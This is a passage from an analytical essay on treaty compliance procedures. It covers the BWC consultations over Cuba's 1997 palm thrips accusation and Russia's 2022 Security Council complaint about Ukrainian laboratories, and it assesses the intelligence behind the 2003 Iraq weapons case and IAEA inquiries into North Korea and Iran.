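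The parties must cooperate with the meeting, and a state asked for clarification is supposed to give it. The meeting can ask for specialised help through the UN. It can also lodge a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI, and any party can do so on its own. A complaint from the meeting would be close to an agency referral, since many governments would make it together, but the parties would first have to agree on it. The 1991 conference pointed to the review conferences' rules of procedure for cases where consensus failed, and in practice the parties have sought consensus.

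The deadlines were an improvement on the Seabed Treaty, which has none. The rest of the procedure depends on the information governments choose to provide. Nobody has a right to visit a site or take a sample, and the meeting has no secretariat to examine that information.

Myrdal had also wanted to make open reporting compulsory, but the parties agreed only to a voluntary annual exchange of information about their laboratories and outbreaks. Zanders counts 99 reports from 184 parties in 2022, and no collective body analyses the reports.

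### Cuba and the palm thrips

Cuba was the first to use the procedure. On 21 October 1996 an American government aircraft released a visible cloud as it flew over Cuba on an authorized route from Florida to Grand Cayman. It was on its way to Colombia to help destroy drug crops. On 18 December, officials in Matanzas province found *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that feeds on crops. The insect spread quickly and did serious economic damage. Cuba concluded that the aircraft had dropped it.

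In February 1997, the United States said its pilot had made the cloud with his aircraft's smoke generator, to mark his position after seeing a Cuban airliner flying below. It repeated this explanation in May, when the State Department called the accusation "deliberate disinformation".

Cuba first informed the UN Secretary-General, asked the Food and Agriculture Organization for help against the insects, and put its case to the UN Disarmament Commission, which took no action. On 30 June 1997 it turned to Article V and asked Russia, as a depositary, to convene a formal consultative meeting.

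It wasn't obvious that the convention covered insects. The British draft of 1969 had banned causing disease "by infection or infestation", but the negotiators dropped that language along with the ban on use. Several governments, including the American one, had doubts about hearing the case under the BWC, but they agreed to hear it without prejudice to the legal question. This was a sensible decision because it kept the meeting from ending in an argument about definitions, which is how the ENMOD debate over the Gulf War oil fires had ended.

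Cuba could show that an aircraft equipped for spraying had released something and that a pest new to the island appeared eight weeks later, but it could not show that the first caused the second. *Thrips palmi* had been spreading through the Caribbean since the 1980s and had reached Florida by about 1990, so it could have arrived in Cuba another way. The timing is equally consistent with Cuba's account and with an ordinary infestation.

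Some fairly basic checks could have narrowed this down. An engineer could have examined whether the aircraft's equipment was able to disperse live insects or their eggs. A laboratory could have compared the genes of the Cuban insects with those of populations elsewhere in the region. The Trench finds no sign that Cuba challenged the United States to prove what the equipment could do, and the United States did not ask for a genetic comparison. Neither government requested an investigation under the Secretary-General's mechanism for alleged use, which had existed for about a decade. This looks like a missed opportunity, particularly for the United States, since it was confident of its innocence and genetic evidence might have supported it.

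### The meeting and the chair's letter

The formal consultative meeting opened in Geneva on 25 August 1997, within the 60-day limit. Ian Soutar, a British diplomat, chaired it. The meeting was scheduled for three days, but the arguments seem to have taken up only the first. Cuba presented its case, the United States replied, and other delegations commented. Several said they could not immediately reach a conclusion on such a technical matter.

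Cuba also asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions. The United States objected that its explanations had already answered them. The meeting did nothing more about the request, and Cuba stopped pursuing it.

The final report did not take a position on the accusation. It noted that some states thought the meeting had not fully resolved the matter in the time available, and it recorded a view that the parties had met their obligation to consult by holding the meeting. Governments then had until 27 September to submit written comments, including those of their technical experts. Twelve states did so, and Cuba and the United States responded. The proceedings were confidential, and according to Zanders, whose account draws on the meeting documents, the parties made only the final report public.

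Soutar summed up the consultations in a letter to the parties on 15 December, with the twelve submissions attached. He reported that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion" because of the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time. Both difficulties were real, since Cuba had made its request eight months after the flight and nobody had sent investigators to collect evidence that might have made the subject less complex.

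Zanders thinks more time or better science would have made no difference, because a conclusion needed the agreement of every participant, including Cuba and the United States. I think he is right about the formal outcome, but a laboratory result could still have changed what the other governments believed, even if Cuba had refused to accept it.

Zanders suggests one remedy in *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, which is to let the parties decide by a qualified majority. He cautions that a vote records the collective judgement of governments and does not establish a fact. In 1997, the parties would have had to base that judgement on two conflicting accounts and a set of comments on them.

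Soutar's remedy was the protocol that the parties were then negotiating, which would have given the BWC a verification system and an organization with the power to investigate. *Article V* (Sims 1999) analyses a draft under which the organization's members could bring a serious case to the UN together with "relevant information and conclusions". The BWC would then have had an agency referral as well as its complaint clause. The United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001, and the negotiations collapsed.

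Consultation gave Cuba a hearing. Within six months of its request, Cuba had presented its evidence to the other parties, the United States had answered in front of them, and a dozen governments had commented in writing. The Soviet Union never faced a similar process over Sverdlovsk. The two sides took the dispute no further, and Cuba did not bring the case to the Security Council. The Trench credits the meeting with managing the conflict, but no one with the authority to rule on the matter ever established whether the aircraft had released the insects.

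## Russia's 2022 complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

Cuba dropped its accusation after the consultative meeting of 1997. In 2022 Russia used the same procedure, also failed to get a finding, and took its complaint to the Security Council, which voted on it nine days later. Russia's complaint is still the only one made under Article VI of the BWC.

### From the invasion to Geneva

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. According to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), Russia announced on 6 March that its forces had found evidence of American-funded military biological work in Ukraine, including documents about components of biological weapons. Five days later, Russia's ambassador told the Council that the US Defense Department was funding and supervising at least 30 laboratories in Ukraine, where scientists were making diseases such as plague, anthrax and cholera more dangerous.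 The United States and Ukraine denied the allegations. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the organization knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and her office repeated this throughout the year.

The United States did not deny helping Ukrainian laboratories. It described the work as the kind of peaceful cooperation that Article X of the convention encourages, such as strengthening health systems against infectious disease. Quinn reported in *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States* (2022) that the American ambassador told the Council that Russia itself had cooperated with the United States in this way for nearly two decades, including on biological threats. So the argument was mostly about what the laboratories were for, which is hard to settle from documents.

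Russia brought the allegations to three formal Council meetings by the middle of May, without result. It then turned to Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention. On 13 June it sent the United States and Ukraine lists of questions, and on 29 June it asked for a formal consultative meeting. In August the United States replied that the lists contained no factual questions, only assertions and misreadings of documents that Russia claimed to have obtained during the war.

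The meeting ran from 5 to 9 September, and 89 states attended. Ukraine and the United States answered the accusations one by one. The final report recorded that the parties had reached no consensus on the outcome.

This time the parties published their statements, so outsiders can see where each government stood. Few backed Russia. Belarus, China, Cuba, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe joined it in a statement on the results, while a much larger, mostly Western group called the allegations fabricated. A third group, which included Brazil, Chile, Indonesia and South Africa, was almost as large as the Western one and more cautious. Arms Control Law describes the states that rejected Russia's case as an overwhelming majority, which seems too strong given the size of this third group.

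### What the complaint contained

Russia lodged its complaint on 24 October in a letter to the Council's president, arguing that Ukraine and the United States had still not given the "necessary explanations". The letter and its attachments came to 309 pages and included lists of questions for the two governments, the papers Russia had submitted in Geneva, and a draft resolution.

The dossier's length was a little misleading because, according to Arms Control Law, it included everything Russia had already shown at its press conferences and at earlier Council meetings. France's ambassador said Russia had admitted it had nothing new. Norway, then an elected member of the Council, went through the documents in detail. In *SC* (Heimerback, 2022), the text of Norway's statement after the vote, its deputy ambassador said they consisted mostly of Russia's own assertions, interpretations and conclusions.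 Norway thought the documents in fact suggested that the cooperation was peaceful.

The origin of the documents also weakened the complaint. Russia had gathered material from Ukrainian laboratories in territory its army had occupied, and no neutral party had custody of the papers between the laboratory and the Council. Even a genuine and damning document would therefore have been hard to authenticate, as would any samples an investigator might have collected later in the occupied areas.

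Russia's opponents often cited the UN's statements that it had no evidence of a weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, correctly objected that the UN disarmament office relied on Ukraine's own declarations and had no means of verifying them. The office had never been in a position to look for a weapons programme, and the Soviet programme shows how much a state can leave out of what it tells others. But under Article VI the complaining state is expected to provide evidence, and the UN's lack of knowledge was not evidence for Russia's case.

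### A commission of fifteen governments

The draft resolution, S/2022/821, would have set up a commission of all fifteen Council members. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022), the commission was to report to the Council, with recommendations, by 30 November, and then inform the BWC's review conference, due to open in Geneva on 28 November. The Secretary-General and the convention's small support office would have helped the commission.

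The draft did not specify who would chair the commission, how it would reach decisions, or whether scientists would do any of the work. Russia would have had a seat and so helped to judge its own accusation. The United States, one of the two states it accused, would also have had a seat, but Ukraine, the other, would not, because it was not on the Council.

Nebenzia told the Council on 27 October that Russia wanted to establish and dispatch the commission, which suggests visits to laboratories. Nobody explained how these visits would work during the war. Although the BWC obliges its parties to cooperate, a team would have needed Ukraine's permission to enter, and Russian forces held some of the territory.

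Russia held two rounds of negotiations on the text, on 26 and 31 October. Some members asked for a precise mandate and structure, noting that this would be the first investigation under Article VI and so a model for later ones. On 1 November, Russia put the draft forward for a vote without changing it, according to Security Council Report. Russia may have been short of time, since longer negotiations would have pushed the commission's report past the review conference.

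Russia had no agreed procedure to follow, so it had to improvise. It could do so only because it sat on the Council. A party to the convention that is not on the Council can complain, but it has to find a member willing to propose a resolution.

### The vote

The Council met on the afternoon of 2 November and finished in 42 minutes. Russia and China voted for the draft, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and all ten elected members abstained.

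A resolution needs nine votes in favor, and this one had two. The three Western permanent members voted against it, but their votes did not count as vetoes, because a permanent member's negative vote is a veto only when a draft has at least nine votes in favor.

Arms Control Law also concludes that the Council treated the vote as procedural, because its president announced that the draft had failed to obtain the required number of votes and did not mention the negative vote of a permanent member. That would be an important precedent, because the next complainant could get an investigation with any nine votes, even if a permanent member voted against it. But one would expect the same announcement for a substantive draft that fell seven votes short. The Council has treated decisions to investigate as substantive since the 1940s, and it is unlikely to have abandoned this practice without anybody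 saying so.

### Why ten members abstained

Norway was mainly concerned about the precedent and wanted to protect future requests made in good faith. It concluded that Russia had not shown "probable cause" for an investigation, and it objected that Russia had written the resolution on its own complaint. Heimerback contrasted this with the Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons, which is not subject to the Council's veto.

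Mexico read Article VI as requiring a state that alleges a violation to supply evidence before the next step. In Mexico's view, Russia had not done so, either in the debate or in the negotiations on the draft. Mexico's delegate added that a commission could not realistically be formed and report within 28 days, and suggested that Russia take its concerns to the review conference.

India avoided the question of evidence. In *UNSC resolution invoking Article VI of the BWC* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2022), it said the parties concerned should deal with such matters through consultation and cooperation. It also called for a legally binding protocol with a verification mechanism that would apply equally to every state, and hoped the dispute would give governments a reason to negotiate one.

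Albania, Brazil and Ireland agreed with Norway and Mexico that the evidence was insufficient. Ghana was more guarded, but said an investigation should require a compelling prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to need an answer. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on how Article VI should work before the Council used it. Kenya said only that credible allegations should be taken seriously. Gabon did not speak.

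These explanations amount to the first standard of proof for Article VI. Several members expected enough evidence to justify an inquiry, and some expected more evidence than a state had already presented at a consultative meeting. Arms Control Law suggests that the parties make the second expectation a written rule, so that a state could not base a complaint on evidence that a consultative meeting had found inconclusive. The rule would need a carefully worded exception, because an accused state could otherwise block consensus at the meeting to have good evidence treated as inconclusive.

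### Russia's reply

Russia answered that the Council had refused to apply the treaty. In *Explanation of vote by First Deputy Permanent Representative Dmitry Polyanskiy*, a speech given just before the vote, Russia's deputy ambassador accused Western governments of substituting their national assessments for a decision of the Council. He thought they feared a commission in which every Council member would have a seat. After the vote, he said the Council had failed to activate the mechanism in Article VI and Western countries behaved as though the law did not apply to them.

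China made a milder version of this argument. It said that some of Russia's questions from the September meeting remained unanswered and that a fair investigation could settle them, but it did not endorse the allegations.

The legal part of the argument is weak. Under Article VI, the Council "may" investigate a state's complaint but does not have to. It held two meetings and declined to investigate. China's point is better, because a state with nothing to hide might welcome an investigation. But other governments would have to be able to trust that investigation, and the draft did not offer one they could trust.

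### Should Russia and the United States have voted?

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a party to a dispute, even a permanent member, "shall abstain from voting" on Security Council decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. The rule was a compromise reached in the negotiations that created the UN. The United States and Britain wanted to stop any Council member from judging its own case, even when the Council was considering sanctions or force. The Soviet Union opposed any weakening of the veto. The three governments agreed that a party to a dispute must abstain on peaceful settlement but could vote on enforcement.

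Whether the rule applied in November 2022 depends on three things.

- **Was it a Chapter VI decision?** Probably. The draft did not name a chapter, but it proposed only an investigation, which Article 34 in Chapter VI expressly allows. It did not declare a threat to the peace or use the language of enforcement, and it left out any link between the laboratories and the war.
- **Was there a dispute?** This is hard to deny. One state had accused two others of breaking a treaty, they had rejected the accusation, and all three had spent a week arguing about it in Geneva. The Charter also speaks of "situations", to which the rule does not apply, and governments have often used that word to escape it.
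- **Were Russia and the United States parties to it?** Russia had made the complaint and the United States was one of its two targets.

On the text of the Charter, then, both should have abstained. Both voted, and the Council let them.

Applying the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain would not have changed the result. Without the Russian and American votes, the draft would have had one vote in favor, two against and twelve abstentions. Even if all ten elected members had joined China, giving the draft eleven votes, France and the United Kingdom could still have vetoed it, because they were not parties to the dispute. The rule helps a complainant only if no other permanent member would use its veto to protect the accused permanent member. The Soviet Union probably had no such protector in 1980, when its relations with China were hostile, so the rule might have mattered if the United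 States had complained about Sverdlovsk.

Council members followed the rule at first. France and Britain abstained in 1946 on proposals about their troops in Syria and Lebanon, and Britain abstained again in 1947 in its dispute with Albania over the Corfu Channel. India and Pakistan abstained on Kashmir in the early 1950s, and Argentina abstained in 1960 when the Council criticized Israel for abducting Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. Members had abstained in about a dozen such cases by 1960, and in almost none since. In 1976 France vetoed a resolution about its own referendum on the island of Mayotte. Several members objected afterwards, and the president told them they should have objected before the vote. On 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft deploring its invasion of Ukraine. Only Norway said that Russia should have abstained, and it also spoke after the vote.

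States have not given up on the rule. The Nordic countries have jointly called for stronger practice under it, and in 2023 Germany accused Russia of violating it, so it is hard to argue that UN members have tacitly agreed to its repeal. But the rule is hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice advised in 1971 that the Council must first determine that a dispute exists and which members are parties to it, and the Council has never formally voted on that question. If it did, a permanent member could claim a veto over the answer, as it can over whether a matter is procedural. The legal scholar Andreas Zimmermann sensibly argues that the veto cannot extend this far, because the rule would then be meaningless, but nobody has tested his argument.

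The United States could have tested the abstention rule in 2022 by abstaining and challenging Russia to do the same. The draft was certain to fail, so an American abstention would not have changed the result. The United States presumably voted because abstaining might have set a precedent that bound it in a later dispute.

### A weak case or an isolated accuser

The result can be read as a success for the complaint route, since the Council rejected a state's poorly supported accusation within days. The elected members' votes support this reading. Russia needed seven of the ten and got none, even though several were not automatic votes against it. Brazil, Gabon and India had abstained a month earlier on a Western-backed draft condemning Russia's referendums in occupied Ukraine. Gabon had called for an impartial inquiry into the laboratories as late as 27 October, and Ghana and Kenya had sounded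 open to one.

The Council may also have been judging Russia more than its evidence. Russia was eight months into an invasion of the country it was accusing. Ireland said that Russia was misusing the convention to justify the war, and Albania told Russia in its explanation of vote to bring its troops home. According to Arms Control Law, the war had reduced Russia's diplomatic influence, which made its case harder to argue. The three permanent members that voted against Russia's draft had voted a month earlier to condemn its referendums.

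A case in which a respected state brought equally weak evidence, or an isolated one brought strong evidence, would help separate the two explanations. The nearest comparison is Cuba's case in 1997. Cuba was not at war with the country it accused, but its evidence was also weak and it also failed to persuade the other parties. This slightly favors evidence as the explanation, although Cuba never put its case to a vote. The weak evidence and the poor design of the commission seem enough to explain the elected members' votes in 2022. Six of the ten cited the evidence in some form, including governments with little wish to take sides.

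But the Council's ability to reject a bad case is weak evidence of what it would do with a good one. Suppose Russia had produced convincing proof and won over all ten elected members. The draft would have had twelve votes, and the United States could have vetoed it alone. A complaint against a permanent member fails however strong the evidence, so the accused's standing matters more than the complainant's.

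The Council rejected the request for an investigation without making a finding about the laboratories, and Russia has kept making the accusation. In October 2026, as RT reported in *МИД* (2026), a Russian official told a General Assembly committee that Moscow was still waiting for American answers about Ukraine. Western governments had predicted that Russia would reject any finding it disliked, and they may be right. But an independent finding could still have been useful to the governments that had declined to take a side in Geneva.

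### The compliance talks in 2026

Russia took its allegations to the review conference in December 2022, but the final document did not mention them. The conference did set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group's talks were the first serious ones on verification since the protocol negotiations collapsed in 2001.

The working group met for its ninth and second-to-last session in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end governments had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report. That figure overstates the progress, because the group works by consensus and agreement on each paragraph is provisional until governments accept the whole document. A dispute about another subject could therefore block the text on verification.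 NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out the dispute over controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology, where some states want easier access and others want to keep their right to refuse transfers.

The verification text is modest and would create another working group, open to all parties, to discuss what verification might involve. On the last morning in August, the Netherlands presented a compromise on the agenda, which delegations accepted within minutes, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The new group would discuss prohibited activities, biological agents and toxins and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. This list closely follows Article I of the convention, and the Dutch facilitator said the wording was meant to let the experts decide what to discuss.

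Governments were still arguing that week about whether any arrangements could be legally binding. The United States raised questions about the phrase "legally binding", and India asked that any arrangements apply equally to all parties. Iran and Russia had objected to the draft report in recent sessions, and a week before the August meeting their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the BWC.

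On 20 October 2026, Russia and 17 other states asked the Secretary-General to review his mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). Norway had praised this mechanism for its independence from the Council.

UNODA lists the working group's final session for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 review conference, said in August that he was optimistic about a deal, but warned that without one the whole process risked "imploding". If governments agree, their recommendations go to the next review conference in 2027, and the talks on verification would begin after that. Until those talks produce an agreement, a state that suspects a violation of the BWC has the same options Russia had in 2022.

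## The 2003 case against Iraq: intelligence from states as evidence

Much of Russia's evidence against Ukraine in 2022 came from territory its army had occupied, and several Council members thought it too weak to justify an inquiry. The United States had far more sources in 2003, when it accused Iraq of hiding nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. It had satellite photographs, intercepted conversations and accounts from defectors, and its secretary of state, Colin Powell, spent about 90 minutes presenting them to the Security Council on 5 February. The case was mostly wrong. The Arms Control Association reported that a commission set up by President George W. Bush told him in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

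Powell relied on the Council's own demands rather than a treaty's complaint clause. The Council had ordered Iraq to disarm after the Gulf War of 1991, and in November 2002 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last chance to comply. In his speech, Powell reminded members that they had put the burden of proof on Iraq (Powell 2003, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, White House transcript). A state that complains under a treaty usually can't count on that advantage.

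The speech is still a good test of state-supplied intelligence, because UN inspectors and a US government team also examined its claims. The inspectors were already at work in Iraq. The IAEA handled nuclear questions, and UNMOVIC, a UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles. After the American-led invasion in March, the US team, called the Iraq Survey Group, searched the country for the weapons.

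### The aluminium tubes

Iraq had been trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. Powell said that most American experts thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He acknowledged that other experts and the Iraqis said the tubes were for rockets, but he found it odd that Iraq would make rockets to a higher standard than the United States did.

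Powell did not say who the other experts were. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of the presidential inquiry, they included the Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, and his own State Department's intelligence bureau. The Energy Department judged that the tubes could be made to work in a centrifuge but were poorly suited to it. Iraq's pre-1991 prototype had four or five times the capacity of a centrifuge made from these tubes.

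The tubes also had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The US Army's experts on conventional weapons had called rockets a highly unlikely use for the tubes, but their two main rocket analysts did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency declined because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

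IAEA inspectors went to Iraq, asked for the files on the tubes and interviewed the people involved. Iraq supplied design documents, procurement records, committee minutes and samples. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, explained the tubes' strange specifications in his report to the Council on 7 March 2003, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. The copies worked badly, and a series of committees changed the specifications. He concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges.

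Powell was not persuaded, and told the Council the same day that a European country had supplied evidence that unguided rockets did not need such fine tolerances. The Iraq Survey Group later agreed with the IAEA, though it found some inconsistencies. Shortly before the war, for example, Iraq had accepted lower-quality local tubes for the same rockets while still trying to buy the expensive ones abroad. The group attributed this mainly to bureaucracy and fear, and said engineers had tightened the specifications to look effective to a demanding boss.

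### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Powell's most vivid claim was that Iraq made biological weapons in factories on trucks and railway cars. He said Iraq had at least seven of these factories, on perhaps 18 trucks, and showed drawings of the equipment inside. He described his main source as an Iraqi chemical engineer who had supervised one of the factories and was there when an accident killed twelve technicians in 1998. Powell said three other sources supported the account.

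The engineer, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany whom the Americans code-named Curveball, had made the story up. According to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, German intelligence interviewed him and passed reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which translated them and gave them to the CIA. The Germans would not let the CIA meet him or read the original transcripts. The only American official who had seen him before the war wondered whether he was who he said he was.

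People inside the CIA had doubts too. Tyler Drumheller, who ran its European operations, says he told his superiors that the source was probably a fabricator. George Tenet, the agency's director, and his deputy, John McLaughlin, deny hearing this. An officer told the presidential commission that he had warned Tenet by telephone before the speech. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that the officer recalled Tenet answering "yeah, yeah" and saying he was exhausted. Tenet remembers a call that evening, but only to ask for a phone number.

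Whoever is right, the doubts never reached Powell, even though he was trying to remove weak material from the speech and his staff had spent days at CIA headquarters going through it item by item.

The three supporting sources added much less than they seemed to. The WMD Commission found that nearly all the intelligence on the mobile factories came from Curveball. It also found that the speech used information from another fabricator, whom intelligence officials had formally discredited almost a year earlier. Nobody had withdrawn his report, so analysts kept using it.

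UNMOVIC could do little to test this claim. On 7 March Blix told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence of mobile production units, and that he wanted Iraq's help in setting up random checks on road traffic (United Nations, 2003). But failing to find 18 trucks among all the trucks in Iraq proved little, as Powell himself had pointed out. The quickest way to test the claim was to question its source, but the inspectors did not know who he was. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that the units had existed.

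### Uranium from Niger

A week before Powell spoke, Bush had told Congress that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. Powell left the claim out of his speech, but it was still before the Council because several governments had given the IAEA documents describing an agreement for Niger to sell Iraq uranium between 1999 and 2001.

This was the easiest of the four claims to check. The IAEA asked Iraq and Niger, which both denied any such deal, and Iraq described a 1999 trip to Niger by one of its officials that might have started the story. The agency also obtained genuine letters from Niger's government and compared their format, contents and signatures with those of the suspect documents. It found that the documents were not authentic, and outside experts agreed. ElBaradei reported this to the Council on 7 March.

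American intelligence agencies had not done this work. In their joint estimate of October 2002, they wrote that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium, based largely on a foreign service's report that Niger planned to send up to 500 tons. They did not withdraw the reporting until several months after the estimate came out. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had looked for uranium abroad after 1991. It found one offer, from a Ugandan businessman in 2001, which Iraq appears to have turned down.

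The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), which covers the period to 1 April, points out that a forged contract does not prove that Iraq never tried to buy uranium.

### The bunkers at Taji

Powell also showed two satellite photographs of an ammunition depot at Taji. He said that four of its bunkers held chemical weapons, and pointed to a building for special guards and equipment and a decontamination truck in the first photograph as signs of this. In the second, taken on 22 December as UN inspectors arrived, both were gone. The inspectors found nothing there, and Powell suspected that somebody had warned Iraq they were coming.

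Blix replied in his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003). He did not name the depot, but *Blix and Powell at odds over weapons checks* (O'Clery) identifies it as Taji. Blix noted that the two pictures were several weeks apart and that Iraq had declared the site, so it would have expected a visit. He said the movements "could just as easily have been a routine activity". In more than 400 inspections, he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew beforehand where his teams were going. Tips from governments had also led them to places where they found only ordinary ammunition, which Iraq was moving around the country for its own reasons.

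Everyone in the chamber could see the photographs, but seeing them was not enough to check the claim. Powell admitted that he found such images hard to read and relied on specialists to interpret them. He knew that a truck had been there and had then left, but the chemical weapons were an inference. The Iraq Survey Group later found neither substantial stocks of them nor credible signs that Iraq had made any after 1991.

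### How the errors got through

Powell told the Council that "solid sources" backed every statement he made. There is no reason to think he was lying, since he believed what the CIA had told him. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, though it did not examine how politicians used those judgments. That finding is more worrying than deliberate fraud would be, because it means honest governments could bring equally bad cases.

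Analysts at first reasonably guessed that Iraq was probably still hiding something, because it had used chemical weapons, had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991 and could not account for old stocks. Over time the guess became an assumption, and they began asking for proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. They treated contrary evidence as deception, so no discovery could have counted against their theory. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely cover story, and the empty bunkers at Taji were taken as evidence of a tip-off.

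Analysts' doubts also disappeared before their findings reached the Council. In the October 2002 estimate, analysts had only "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Powell said there was "no doubt in my mind" that Iraq was working to get the bomb material it lacked. The format of intelligence reports made this worse. The commission found that the short articles in the president's daily briefing left little room to express doubt, and that a steady run of them looked like confirmation even when they all came from one source.

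Secrecy then kept outsiders from catching the mistakes. The intelligence service of Germany, then an elected member of the Council, was handling Curveball, but the other governments Powell was trying to persuade could not question him or learn how little the other three sources added. Iraq had even less opportunity to challenge the evidence. Its ambassador got seven minutes to reply, as he complained two weeks later in a letter to the Secretary-General that included detailed comments (Aldouri 2003). More time might not have persuaded anybody, because Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, but its documents turned out to be the best evidence available on the tubes.

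Several Council members responded to the American case by asking for more time for inspections, and France proposed strengthening them, according to the United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence* (2003). Inspectors were already in Iraq, so these members had an alternative to taking Powell's word, unlike the members who judged Russia's complaint in 2022.

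### What the inspectors left open

The inspectors had found no banned weapons in Iraq apart from a few empty chemical munitions, but they had not cleared it. Blix told the Council that Iraq had still not accounted for many old weapons. One Iraqi document implied that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were missing. He warned members not to assume that the agent existed, but also not to rule it out. He thought resolving the remaining questions would take months.

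The IAEA was more definite. ElBaradei reported on 7 March that after three months of inspections the agency had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme, but it had not finished its review when inspections stopped ten days later.

Powell reasonably answered that the IAEA had been days away from clearing Iraq in 1991, before it discovered a large secret programme. A clean report from inspectors can also be wrong, especially when the suspect is good at hiding things. Saddam Hussein also wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons programmes, according to the Iraq Survey Group finding quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation of the war.

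Powell's claim that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the 150 kilometres the Council allowed did hold up. Missile experts from several countries met that month, reviewed data that Iraq had supplied, and unanimously agreed that it could. UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and Iraq had destroyed 34 by 7 March. This was the part of the American case that outsiders could check most easily, and nearly the only part that the WMD Commission thought the intelligence agencies had got right.

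### Why agencies want intelligence anyway

The inspectors still wanted intelligence because they needed it to find hidden sites. Blix, who had run the IAEA in 1991, recalled that information from a government had helped his inspectors uncover important parts of Iraq's nuclear programme that year. In early 2003 another tip led UNMOVIC to a private house containing documents on enriching uranium with lasers.

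Powell told the Council that the United States was giving the inspectors all the relevant information it could. The IAEA had repeatedly asked governments for information it could act on. They supplied more towards the end, but in the IAEA's view what it received "remained limited".

Blix distinguished between using intelligence and reporting it. Inspectors could follow up any tip, but they could base their reports only on evidence they had examined and could present in public. Two other IAEA investigations show how far this distinction applies.

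### Yongbyon, 1993

North Korea declared its nuclear material to the IAEA in 1992. It said it had separated a small amount of plutonium, a bomb material, once in 1990. The agency's own samples from the Yongbyon nuclear complex suggested that it had done this several times and might therefore have more plutonium than it admitted. UNIDIR notes that the agency gave North Korea several chances that autumn to explain the discrepancy but got no satisfactory answer.

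The United States had satellite images of two sites at Yongbyon that appeared to store nuclear waste and that North Korea seemed to have tried to disguise. Samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium the country had made. In February 1993 the IAEA secretariat showed the images to the Board of Governors in a closed session, which it had never done with such material before.

North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. It also accused the agency of acting on intelligence from a hostile country. This was a fair concern, because the Korean War had ended in an armistice rather than a peace treaty, and if a photograph were enough to open a military base to inspection, the countries with the best satellites could send inspectors wherever they liked.

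But the agency also had samples, which its own inspectors had taken and laboratories could analyse again. The photographs offered a possible explanation for the discrepancy and a place to test it. The Board had to decide only whether inspectors needed to see the buildings, not what was in them. It decided that access was "essential and urgent", and North Korea refused. The noncompliance finding in April therefore did not depend on reading the photographs correctly. Even if the buildings had been empty, the samples would still have needed explaining and North Korea would still have refused an inspection.

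### The documents on Iran

The Iranian case relied more on intelligence. In 2005 the United States showed IAEA officials a large set of files it had obtained the year before. They described work on a uranium compound, on high explosives and on redesigning the nose of a missile to carry a new payload. Together, these activities looked like preparations for a nuclear warhead. The agency called this work the "alleged studies". Iran said the documents were forgeries.

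Most of the alleged work did not involve nuclear material, so inspectors could not simply take samples, and their legal authority to investigate was uncertain. UNIDIR quotes ElBaradei's warning to the Board in September 2005 that the agency had limited authority to investigate weapons work unless the work had some link to nuclear material.

The IAEA checked the files mostly by comparing them with one another, with information from other governments, and with what it had learned from interviews and records of Iranian purchases. By November 2011 it had material from more than ten states. It judged this material credible overall because the accounts agreed on the technical details, the people and organizations involved, and the dates. Iran had confirmed some of the facts but insisted that the work was for civilian or conventional military purposes.

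Site visits were less conclusive. Inspectors took samples at the Parchin military complex in 2005 and found nothing, but they had not visited the building that later intelligence linked to explosives tests. The agency did not get samples from that building until 2015. The test chamber described in the intelligence was not there, and the agency complained that years of construction work had seriously damaged its ability to check what had happened at the site.

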